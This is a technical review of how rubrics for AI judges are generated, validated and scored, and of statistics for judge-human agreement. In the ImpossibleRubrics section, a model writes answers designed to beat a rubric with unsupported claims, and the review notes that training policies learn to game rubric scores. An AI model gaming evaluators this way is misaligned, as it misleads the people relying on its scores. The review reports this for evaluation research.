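The pairs in RubricBench are hard by design, so developers shouldn't expect a 27-point gap on ordinary prompts. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on three broader benchmarks. It averaged 87.0% without a rubric, so even perfect criteria could have added only 13 points. Using its own rubrics lowered the average to 78.5%. On ordinary prompts, the main risk may be that a generated rubric makes a good judge worse. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that a poor rubric can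 be worse than none.

The matching figures are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. If only one of the two annotators thought of a criterion, it could drop out of the final rubric, and a model that wrote the same criterion would get no credit. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well one annotator's rubric matches the other's under the same strict rule, so readers can't tell how much of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between competent people. The accuracy figures don't depend on matching, because they use preferences that people had already recorded in the source datasets.

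Human rubrics have faults too. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) reviewed several sets of expert rubrics before using them in *Rubricon*, and left out the chemistry part of one benchmark because its criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that physicians' answers for HealthBench didn't score highly on the physicians' own rubrics, and Dhole put the average at 0.37 out of 1. This may be because rubric authors list everything they would like to see, while doctors answering a question include only what seems useful.

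Chen and colleagues cite GER-Eval, which found that rubrics written by the same model are consistent with one another but differ considerably from those written by other models. A low match with one human rubric is therefore a reason to check the generated criteria, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

### Later attempts to close the gap

In June 2026 Sun and colleagues reported a method that nearly matched human-written rubrics on RubricBench. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the method scored 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself.

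The method uses a shared bank of 1,024 criteria instead of writing a new rubric for each prompt. To build the bank, a model looks at pairs of answers in which people marked the better one and proposes criteria that the better answer meets more fully. A small network learns to pick criteria based on the words in the prompt, and each criterion gets a learned weight. Over three rounds, the method concentrates on pairs that it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. To judge a new pair, it selects six criteria using only the prompt.

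This result shows that human preferences can make up for missing human rubrics, at least on this benchmark. It is less clear that the method has learned what each task requires:

- A single criterion per prompt already gives 81.5%, while six criteria with equal weights give only 64.3%. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore comes from the top-ranked criterion.
- About a quarter of the benchmark consists of coding problems, and the method gets 83.4% of them right. Yet coding criteria account for only 32 of its roughly 45,700 selections. General and safety criteria account for almost two-thirds.
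- The training pairs come from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but that doesn't remove habits shared by the people who labelled the data.

The method may therefore be predicting which kind of answer people tend to prefer. Sun and colleagues found that their bank has no criterion for whether the answer does what the user asked. When a user wanted a self-introduction polished, the method ranked a neat list of suggestions above the polished text. It still scored below human rubrics on safety (83.8% against 92.5%), and it averaged 87.2% on the three broader benchmarks, barely above the judge with no rubric.

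Two sets of criteria can also be similarly accurate but often disagree. The learned criteria and the human rubrics led to different outcomes on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. Some of these disagreements reveal mistakes in the human rubrics. In one case, a user wanted a short, polite email, and the human rubric favoured a longer reply full of topics the user hadn't mentioned.

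*Rubricon*, published in October 2026, doesn't use human preferences, and its results are closer to the original gap. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. On RubricBench, the rubrics picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time, counting only pairs with a clear difference in score, which was the best result of the six methods tested.

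Tkachenko and colleagues also scored eight models' answers to each task with both the generated rubric and an expert one, and compared the resulting rankings. Across four benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For some tasks, GPT-5.1 could use experts' reasoning or sample answers, so the comparison didn't test the model's unaided knowledge. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

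*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) suggests that models can often generate the right criteria but can't identify which ones matter. Its four test tasks were legal and business reviews of the kind done before a company buys another or signs up a supplier, and the expert rubrics had 58 to 73 criteria each. GPT-5.6-sol searched the documents in several ways, for example one contract clause at a time, and produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task. These covered 87.6% of the expert criteria on average.

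A rubric with hundreds of criteria isn't practical, so Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the candidate criteria without looking at the expert rubric. The top 60 covered 34.9% of the expert criteria. When they used the expert rubric to choose, 60 candidates were enough to cover 87.6%, the same share as the full pool. Their ranking gave high scores to candidates that resembled many others, so the top of the list was probably repetitive. Having a model prune the candidates one by one produced a worse rubric than not pruning.

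This could explain why sampling more rubrics didn't help in RubricBench. More samples may add some of the missing criteria, but they also add unnecessary ones, and the judge can't tell them apart. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from four tasks and GPT-5.6-sol also decided which criteria matched. The matching rule was looser than RubricBench's, and the documents contained much of what the experts were looking for. Even a single request to the same model recovered about 78% of the expert criteria, far more than any method in RubricBench.

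### Questions the evidence can't answer

In both the SQL and savings examples, an answer loses credit for being honest about its limits. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested for this fault in *ImpossibleRubrics*. Each of their 169 tasks consists of a question and a small set of documents that can't support the kind of answer requested, for instance because they are inconclusive or contradict each other. Each task also has a "certificate", a list of what an honest answer must say and must not claim. One author reviewed all the certificates by hand.

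The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. It doesn't see the certificate.
2. A second model writes an answer designed to score well on that rubric, whether or not it is honest.
3. A judge uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. A checking model decides whether the second model's answer violates the certificate.

A rubric fails on a task if an answer that violates the certificate scores at least as high as the honest answer. On the 150 tasks used for the main comparison, the failure rates of eleven models' rubrics ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini.

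One task requires a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients, so they give no basis for a figure. But Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", apparently treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer that stated 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

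The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of task. For three Claude models that Qin and colleagues analysed in detail, rubrics failed on 52% to 60% of tasks with insufficient evidence, 16% to 24% of those with conflicting sources, and none of those where the question rested on a false premise. Models seem better at detecting when a question contradicts the documents than when the documents don't settle it.

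Qin and colleagues also selected 45 hard tasks on which at least two of three reference models had failed. The eleven models' failure rates on these tasks ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that just rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64%, and seven of the eleven models did worse. Detailed criteria may increase failures by specifying exactly which unsupported claims the second model should make.

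These percentages depend heavily on the checking model. Qin and colleagues took one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores and changed only the model that checked the answers against the certificates:

| Checking model | Rubrics that failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 of 45 (76%) |

The other two models also flagged all 15 answers that Opus flagged, so the models differ only on answers that Opus did not flag. No person has judged those answers, and it is unclear which model is right. Opus was the checking model in the main comparison, so if the stricter models are right, the range of 8% to 26% is probably too low.

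Rubrics based directly on the certificates didn't fail on any of the 45 hard tasks. This shows that better rubrics are possible, but the checking model used the same certificates, so any error in them would go unnoticed. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, although with so few tasks the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

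The test measures the worst case, since the second model writes answers meant to beat the rubric. Qin and colleagues also ran a milder version on 18 of the hard tasks, in which a model without access to the rubric wrote five answers and the rubric was used to select the best. On 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the rubric never selected a dishonest one. On the other five tasks, none of the answers was honest. Reinforcement learning probably falls somewhere between these two tests, because the policy has no access to the rubric but can learn what scores well over thousands of attempts.

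### A checklist for generated rubrics

These checks cover the faults that turn up most often in the studies above:

- Coverage: Ask someone who knows the subject to list what a good answer needs, using only the prompt, and then look for anything the generated rubric lacks. Pay particular attention to requirements that the user didn't state.
- Necessity: For each criterion, consider whether an answer could fail it and still be good. If so, remove the criterion or give it a low weight.
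- Strictness: Make sure that each criterion accepts any reasonable way of meeting the requirement, such as a different software library. It should also be specific enough that a wrong answer can't pass.
- Refusal and uncertainty: Score an answer that admits what it doesn't know and one that bluffs. The honest answer should win when the question can't be answered as asked, and a needless refusal should lose when it can.

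## What people should decide and how to ask them

The simplest way to involve an expert is to show them a generated rubric, ask for corrections, and use the approved version from then on. This works only if the expert knows what they want before reading any answers and can notice missing criteria, and both assumptions are doubtful.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, describe EvalGen, a tool for developers who want to check a model's outputs automatically. It has four steps:

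1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria. The developer edits, deletes and adds criteria, and chooses whether code or a judge should check each one.
2. GPT-4 writes several versions of each check, either as Python code or as instructions for a judge.
3. While waiting, the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that best matches those grades, and a report card shows how close the match is.

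Two numbers go into the match. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they fail. EvalGen combines the two:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

A check that fails every output has perfect coverage but an alignment of zero, because it also fails every good one.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses its own criteria. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set also failed 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, the two tools did equally well, though EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE five. SPADE used all the human grades, while EvalGen used only 16 per task. But members of the team chose EvalGen's criteria and also graded the outputs,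 which gave EvalGen an advantage.

Nine developers then used EvalGen to build checks for a model that picks out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Eight liked the suggested criteria. The developers were less sure that the finished checks matched their grades. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

The main reason was that they were still working out their own criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two developers had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after grading some outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities.

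Another criterion banned hashtags. One developer meant that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, and another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check for the # character, which matched only the second developer's grades.

Both developers could have approved "no hashtags" in advance without noticing that they disagreed. A single approval settles a rubric's wording, but people often discover what should count as a pass only when they apply it. Training makes this problem worse because the policy keeps developing new behaviors, such as praising its own answers.

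Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, just as courts keep reinterpreting the law when new cases arrive. That is plausible, but a study of nine people working for up to 40 minutes each is too small and short to establish it.

### Drift or overfitting

Changing a criterion after reading the answers doesn't necessarily improve it. The developers who changed "all" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard so that the model could meet it.

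In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility and compare it to overfitting. They asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for three tasks in their field, such as giving dietary advice to someone with Crohn's disease. Ten lay users, who had seen a dietitian or had help with their studies, did the same, as did five language models. Each person and model first wrote criteria from the task alone, then read three answers and revised or added to the list.

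The dietitians, lay users and models wrote different criteria from the start. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user required every ingredient and nutrition fact to be listed. GPT-4o wrote a criterion requiring "a detailed assessment" of added sugars but didn't set a limit. The dietitians also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria requiring follow-up questions to the user, while the lay users and models wrote none at this stage. The missing interest rate in RubricBench's savings example was a similar case.

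Reading the answers helped the experts catch mistakes. After one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion ruling both out. The models didn't flag the problem. They mostly turned what was already in the answers into criteria, and sometimes contradicted the experts. For example, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but GPT-4o wrote a criterion requiring a breakdown of the steps that followed.

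But reading the answers also led the experts to write criteria about features those answers happened to have, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2. They may have overlooked something important at first, or they may have been reacting to the three particular answers they read. We can't tell which, because Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's criteria led to more accurate scores. They also used models from 2024 with very simple prompts, so current models would probably write more specific criteria.

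One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the reason for a change would still apply to an answer nobody has read yet. The dietitian's objection to carb cycling would still apply, but a demand for bullet points might be based only on how tidy one answer looked. The old and new versions can then be tried on fresh answers, preferably from a different model.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend a staged workflow. Experts write criteria before seeing any answers and, if the budget allows, return later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users contribute during usability testing, when they are reading answers anyway. Models draft basic criteria from the task alone, so that they can't copy features of flawed answers. The workflow was untested when it was proposed. It seems to conflict with the advice of some EvalGen users, who wished they had graded outputs before choosing criteria. An expert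 can do both by writing a first list before seeing any answers and recording every later change.

### Approving a rubric and writing one

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), people wrote rubrics and then approved generated ones. The benchmark contains 615 questions from business school cases. For each question, a model turned the instructor's solution into a rubric, which a judge used to grade answers.

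Three annotators with experience of grading business cases checked ten of the questions. Before seeing the generated rubric or the judge's score, each annotator read the instructor's solution, wrote a rubric and used it to grade a model's answer. They then rated the generated rubric "acceptable" or "mainly acceptable" in 100% of their judgments, and the judge's score in 96%.

The scores agreed much less often. The judge's score was within ten percentage points of an annotator's in 40% of comparisons, while two annotators' scores were that close in 46.7%. With three annotators and ten questions, there were 30 comparisons of each kind, so these figures represent 12 and 14 comparisons. This sample is too small to show whether the judge agrees with people as closely as they agree with one another. Agreement between annotators is also a low standard, since their scores were more than ten points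 apart in over half of the comparisons.

The 100% acceptance rate does rule out some problems. Three experienced graders would probably have objected if a rubric had contradicted the instructor's solution or demanded something irrelevant. But it doesn't show that the rubrics were complete or that they led to the right grades, for several reasons:

- People who review a finished rubric tend to be anchored by it. They consider whether each line is reasonable, and nothing on the page prompts them to think of a line that isn't there. Writing their own rubric first gave these annotators something to compare it with, but they still made the final judgment with the generated one in front of them.
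- The annotators and the model worked from the same solution. If the instructor forgot something important, both rubrics could omit it.
- Acceptance is compatible with very different grades. On one question, the annotators' own scores for the same answer ranged from 0% to 100%.
- The annotators didn't review any deliberately faulty rubrics, so nobody knows how often they would have rejected one.

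A developer can easily test whether reviewers notice missing criteria by deleting an important one from some of the rubrics and counting how often reviewers notice the omission. If they usually miss it, their approval of the other rubrics is weak evidence that those rubrics are complete.

Comparing independently written lists, as RubricBench did, is more informative because it shows what each list leaves out that the other includes.

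### How physicians wrote HealthBench

HealthBench is the best-known set of expert-written rubrics, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). In an example from the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* page, an answer earns 5 points if it explains why a patient needs insulin.

Most of the criteria apply to a single conversation, including 85% of the 41,180 in the subset used by *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries. The rest were repeated uses of 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations, such as one on referring emergencies. A consensus criterion counts for a conversation only if most of the reviewing physicians agreed that it belonged there.

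Physicians also graded model answers against the consensus criteria, and OpenAI used these grades to check its judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the grades and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met a criterion. The grades don't cover criteria written for a single conversation, so they don't show how a second physician would have applied those criteria.

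Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing seven outliers' votes barely changed the disagreement rate. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty did not affect the odds. Adding the missing information to a prompt may therefore settle some disputes that replacing the graders wouldn't. However, missing context accounted for only about 3% of the disagreement, most of which remained unexplained.

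*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose criteria and weights without giving reasons for their priorities. Its own rubrics come from clinical guidelines, so readers can trace each criterion to published evidence. A later Chinese project, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), keeps physicians in charge but divides the work among 14 of them: two set the scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two ruled on disputed criteria. Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour and match the strength of the evidence in its wording, so that "suggestive of" didn't become "diagnostic of". Physicians with a direct conflict of interest couldn't take part in final decisions on criteria.

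### What expert rubrics cost

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost and results of clinicians' rubrics with those of generated ones. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe, an AI system that turns recordings of medical visits into notes. For each of 823 cases, a clinician read three to five notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote criteria. A judge then scored each of those two notes three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

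Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics created passed. Some of the failures may have been early drafts, but the result is still a warning that a clinician can know which note is better and write criteria that don't lead a judge to the same conclusion.

An accepted rubric took a clinician about 18 minutes and cost $29.50, assuming pay of $100 an hour. A rubric written by OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.02. At those prices, rubrics for 20,000 training prompts would cost $590,000 from clinicians and $400 from o3.

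To compare the results, Shah and colleagues ranked ten notes per case with each rubric and measured the rank correlation between rubrics. They repeated this for seven versions of Hyperscribe:

| Rubrics compared | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| A clinician's and o3's | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

By the end, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Much of this convergence happened because the clinicians' rubrics came to agree less with each other. The later notes were better, typically scoring about 95%, so they differed less in quality.

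Shah and colleagues also credit improvement in the generated rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the same rubrics were apparently used to score all seven versions and only the notes changed. Every rubric, whoever wrote it, had to include a criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition, which probably made the rankings more alike. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study.

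The results therefore support using cheap AI-written rubrics to look for changes in a product that already works well. They give less reason to rely on them when answers vary widely in quality, as they may early in training. In the first four versions, where scores varied more, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other noticeably better than with o3's.

Having an expert edit a generated draft should cost something in between, but Shah and colleagues didn't measure this. They let clinicians start from a blank page or a partly filled rubric and didn't report the two separately.

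The evidence on editing generated rubrics is mostly opinion. *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (Riahi, Patukale and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 25 school teachers wrote a rubric for a programming exercise by hand and then generated one. They described the generated rubrics as strong first drafts that needed substantial editing, often because the language was generic or wrong for the students' age. Some worried that inexperienced teachers would just copy and paste them. The study didn't measure how much time the drafts saved or whether the edited rubrics were better.

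### A procedure for setting criteria

Expert time is best spent on criteria that a model is likely to miss. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. The models reliably met 70.7% of the unstated formatting requirements but only 22.9% of the unstated requirements that apply in particular situations, such as mentioning visas when a trip crosses a border. A model that overlooks such a requirement in its answers may well overlook it when writing a rubric too.

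| Kind of criterion | Who should decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | A model drafts it and an editor checks it | Gives a dose for the first four hours |
| Facts, limits and prohibitions | An expert | Recommends about 150 mEq, not the full 780 |
| Applies only in some situations | An expert | Warns about an interaction if the patient takes both drugs |
| Clarity and layout | People who will use the answers | Explains each step in plain language |
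| Weights | An expert, who records the reason | Penalises a dangerous dose more than a missing explanation |

The procedure below combines steps from the studies above, none of which tested the whole sequence.

1. **Write blind.** Take a random sample of prompts and add those where a bad answer could do serious harm. Two people who know the subject each write criteria from the prompt alone, while a model writes its own rubric separately. At Shah and colleagues' prices, two expert rubrics for each of 200 prompts would cost about $11,800.

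2. **Edit with the lists side by side.** A third person adds what the model missed and removes criteria that a good answer could fail. If the model keeps making the same omission, the editor changes its instructions and has it rewrite the rubrics for all the prompts, including those outside the sample.

3. **Settle disagreements without a simple vote.** RubricBench's rule of keeping only agreed criteria can lose a drug interaction that only one physician thought of. *What Prompts Don't Say* kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators considered important, which is safer but makes for longer lists. A compromise is to ask the second expert whether an answer could be good without meeting the disputed criterion. If they still disagree, the editor should check whether the prompt lacks information or the wording has two meanings. Any remaining dispute goes to a reviewer who wrote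 neither list.

4. **Grade real answers before approving anything.** One EvalGen user suggested reading at least 20. They should come from several models and include some bad ones. The experts revise the criteria as they go, write down the reason for each change, and try the new version on answers they haven't read. The rubric should also pass Shah and colleagues' test with the best and worst answers.

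5. **Reopen the rubric when something changes.** The obvious occasions are a new kind of answer from the policy, a change of judge or prompt, and a high score that an expert can't explain. A model update is another. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, performance on unstated requirements fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. After any revision, earlier answers need rescoring before anyone compares them with new ones.

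## Measuring a judge's agreement with human raters

A judge can misapply even good criteria. To check for this, people and the judge grade the same answers with the same rubric, without seeing each other's marks. The measured agreement depends on the statistic used, and the same set of marks can produce 84% with one statistic and 0.11 with another.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Suppose they each pass or fail 100 answers:

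| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, or 84%. But each passes 90% of the answers, so they would often agree even if they handed out passes at random. Both would pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes chance agreement 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

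kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but these cut-offs are only conventions. If each rater had passed half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

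Some researchers regard a low kappa alongside high agreement as a flaw in the statistic, and call it the kappa paradox. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design. It instead reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which assume less chance agreement in such cases. For the table above, PABAK is 0.68 and AC1 is 0.80. Both are high even though the judge passed eight of the ten answers the person failed. If the judge is going to supply training rewards, that 80% false-positive rate is the most useful warning, followed by the kappa of 0.11.

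*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the correct verdicts are known. It recommends instead averaging the share of good answers that the judge passes and the share of bad answers that it fails. If the person in the example is always right, these shares are 91% and 20%, so balanced accuracy is 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Scores, rankings and pairs

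Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as being just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, which suits ordered scores, penalises larger gaps more heavily. In the quadratic version the penalty is the square of the gap, so a two-point difference costs four times as much as a one-point difference:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* that, in school testing, weighted kappa values above 0.70 are generally acceptable and 0.80 is the target for operational use. Weighted kappa can also be misleadingly low when most items get the same score. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in court judgments, two sets of scores for the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed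 by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. It therefore helps to check the full table of score pairs as well.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits total scores from several raters. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

This is the "absolute agreement" form, in which a rater who is always two points too harsh lowers the ICC. Some papers report the ICC for a single rater, and others report it for the average of several raters, which is higher because individual errors partly cancel out. If one rater's ICC is 0.60, the average of five raters has an ICC of 0.88.

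Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of a set of answers. Suppose a person ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D. Four answers make six pairs, and the two raters order five of them the same way, so pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Kendall's tau, one kind of rank correlation, also subtracts the pair they order differently, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

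A judge that scores every answer one point lower than human raters do can still have a perfect rank correlation with them. The offset is harmless in GRPO, where only differences between answers to the same prompt count, but it matters if answers need a fixed score to pass. Because GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, a developer who wants to know how useful a judge will be in training should compute the correlation separately for each prompt. A correlation across prompts can be high just because the judge gives lower scores on harder questions.

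Pairwise accuracy also suits judges that pick the better of two answers, but ties can distort it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench went with a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but they also describe the human verdicts as balanced between the first answer, the second and a tie. Chance agreement should then be about a third, and 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78. The gap more likely arises because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

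| Kind of verdict | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Cohen's kappa, with the false-positive rate |
| Ordered score, such as 1 to 5 | Quadratic weighted kappa, with the share of exact matches |
| Total score from several raters | ICC for absolute agreement |
| Choice between two answers | Pairwise accuracy, with ties reported separately |
| Ranking of several answers to one prompt | Rank correlation |

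### The human baseline

A kappa of 0.65 might be poor for the criterion "states the recommended dose" and excellent for "is tactful". Researchers usually compare a judge's agreement with human raters to how well people agree with one another on the same answers.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, made this comparison for a benchmark of chatbot behaviour that might encourage unhealthy attachment, such as flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Six people worked in three pairs, with each pair labelling 30 replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 90. The judge agreed with people in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other in 88.9% (kappa 0.76). The judge therefore appears to agree with people almost as often as they agree with each other, although 90 replies are too few to rule out a gap of several more points. The human baseline also depends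 on the raters, since the three pairs' kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.93.

A second study used 20 new replies for each of the nine kinds of behaviour. The table shows some of the results:

| Behaviour | Two people agree | Judge and person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal information | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Expressing emotions | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Prolonging the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Deferring to the user | 80.0% | 70.0% |
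| Flattery | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| All nine | 86.7% | 82.2% |

With 20 replies per row, one reply moves the human figure by five points, so most of these differences mean little. The result for flattery is more convincing because two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each agreed with people only 65% of the time. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss the low agreement on flattery.

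The judge can also have trouble with the same criteria as people. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had four instructors and GPT-4o score handwritten answers to a physics exam question about a stone thrown from a roof. In the first round they scored ten answers on six skills, and the ICCs for four of these were:

| Skill | Instructors only | Instructors and GPT-4o |
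|---|---|---|
| Recognising constant acceleration | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Converting vectors | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Identifying the right principles | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Carrying out the mathematics | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Agreement was high where a clear rule determined the score and low where the rater had to judge a partly correct solution. For total scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.88 among the instructors and 0.89 with GPT-4o included. These figures measure the reliability of the raters' average score, so adding any competent rater should raise them. A fifth instructor as reliable as the other four would have raised the ICC to about 0.90, which suggests GPT-4o was slightly less reliable than an instructor.

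In the second round, the raters scored ten different answers with a detailed checklist. The ICC for total scores rose to 0.94 among the instructors and was 0.90 to 0.92 with GPT-4o included. Tang and colleagues then added an example answer with a perfect score to GPT-4o's prompt. For middling answers, the ICC with GPT-4o included fell to between −0.09 and 0.14, compared with 0.89 for the instructors alone. The sample is too small to establish much about checklists or examples in general, but the results show that agreement needs to be measured again after even a small change to the prompt.

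### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 54 judges with a two-step test that included the human baseline. The task was to score an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. Three experts scored each of 1,994 answers, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801.

1. The judge's scores must have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed.
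2. Han and colleagues then averaged the judge's kappas with the three experts. They subtracted the average kappa between experts and divided the result by the standard deviation of the experts' kappas. They called a judge "human-like" if the result was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. This gave 23 human-like judges and four super-consistent ones.

The second step is meant to catch constant errors, which do not affect correlation. In Han and colleagues' illustration, a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

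The label "human-like" is uncertain because the standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of experts. It is also unclear whether super-consistent judges are better. A judge can agree with each expert more than the experts agree with one another by evaluating carefully, or by giving the obvious verdict and missing something that one expert noticed.

The "human-like" label may not hold on other tasks either, particularly those without a reference answer. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the judges given that label, but when Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by kappa, it came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

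### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a yes-or-no test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 answers.

1. Leave out one rater, here called Ana. For each answer, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict as Ana, and the share who gave the same verdict as the judge. For numerical scores, use the distance from the other raters' scores instead.
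2. Count how often the judge matches the others at least as well as Ana does, and how often Ana matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The allowance is 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
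4. Repeat this for every rater, then correct for multiple tests, since a judge that faces many raters will beat some by luck. The correction, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, keeps the expected share of false wins to 5%.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters that the judge beats. The judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

Suppose Ana and the judge match the other raters equally well on 80 of 100 answers, the judge does better on 8, and Ana does better on 12. The judge's share is 88% and Ana's is 92%. If Ana is an expert, the judge only has to beat 72%, and it does (p < 0.001 before the correction). If she is a crowd worker, it has to beat 82%, and the result isn't significant (p = 0.09). A judge can therefore win while being slightly worse than the person it replaces, and it gets more leeway against experts. The leeway makes sense as a decision about cost, but a judge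 that passes isn't necessarily as good as an expert.

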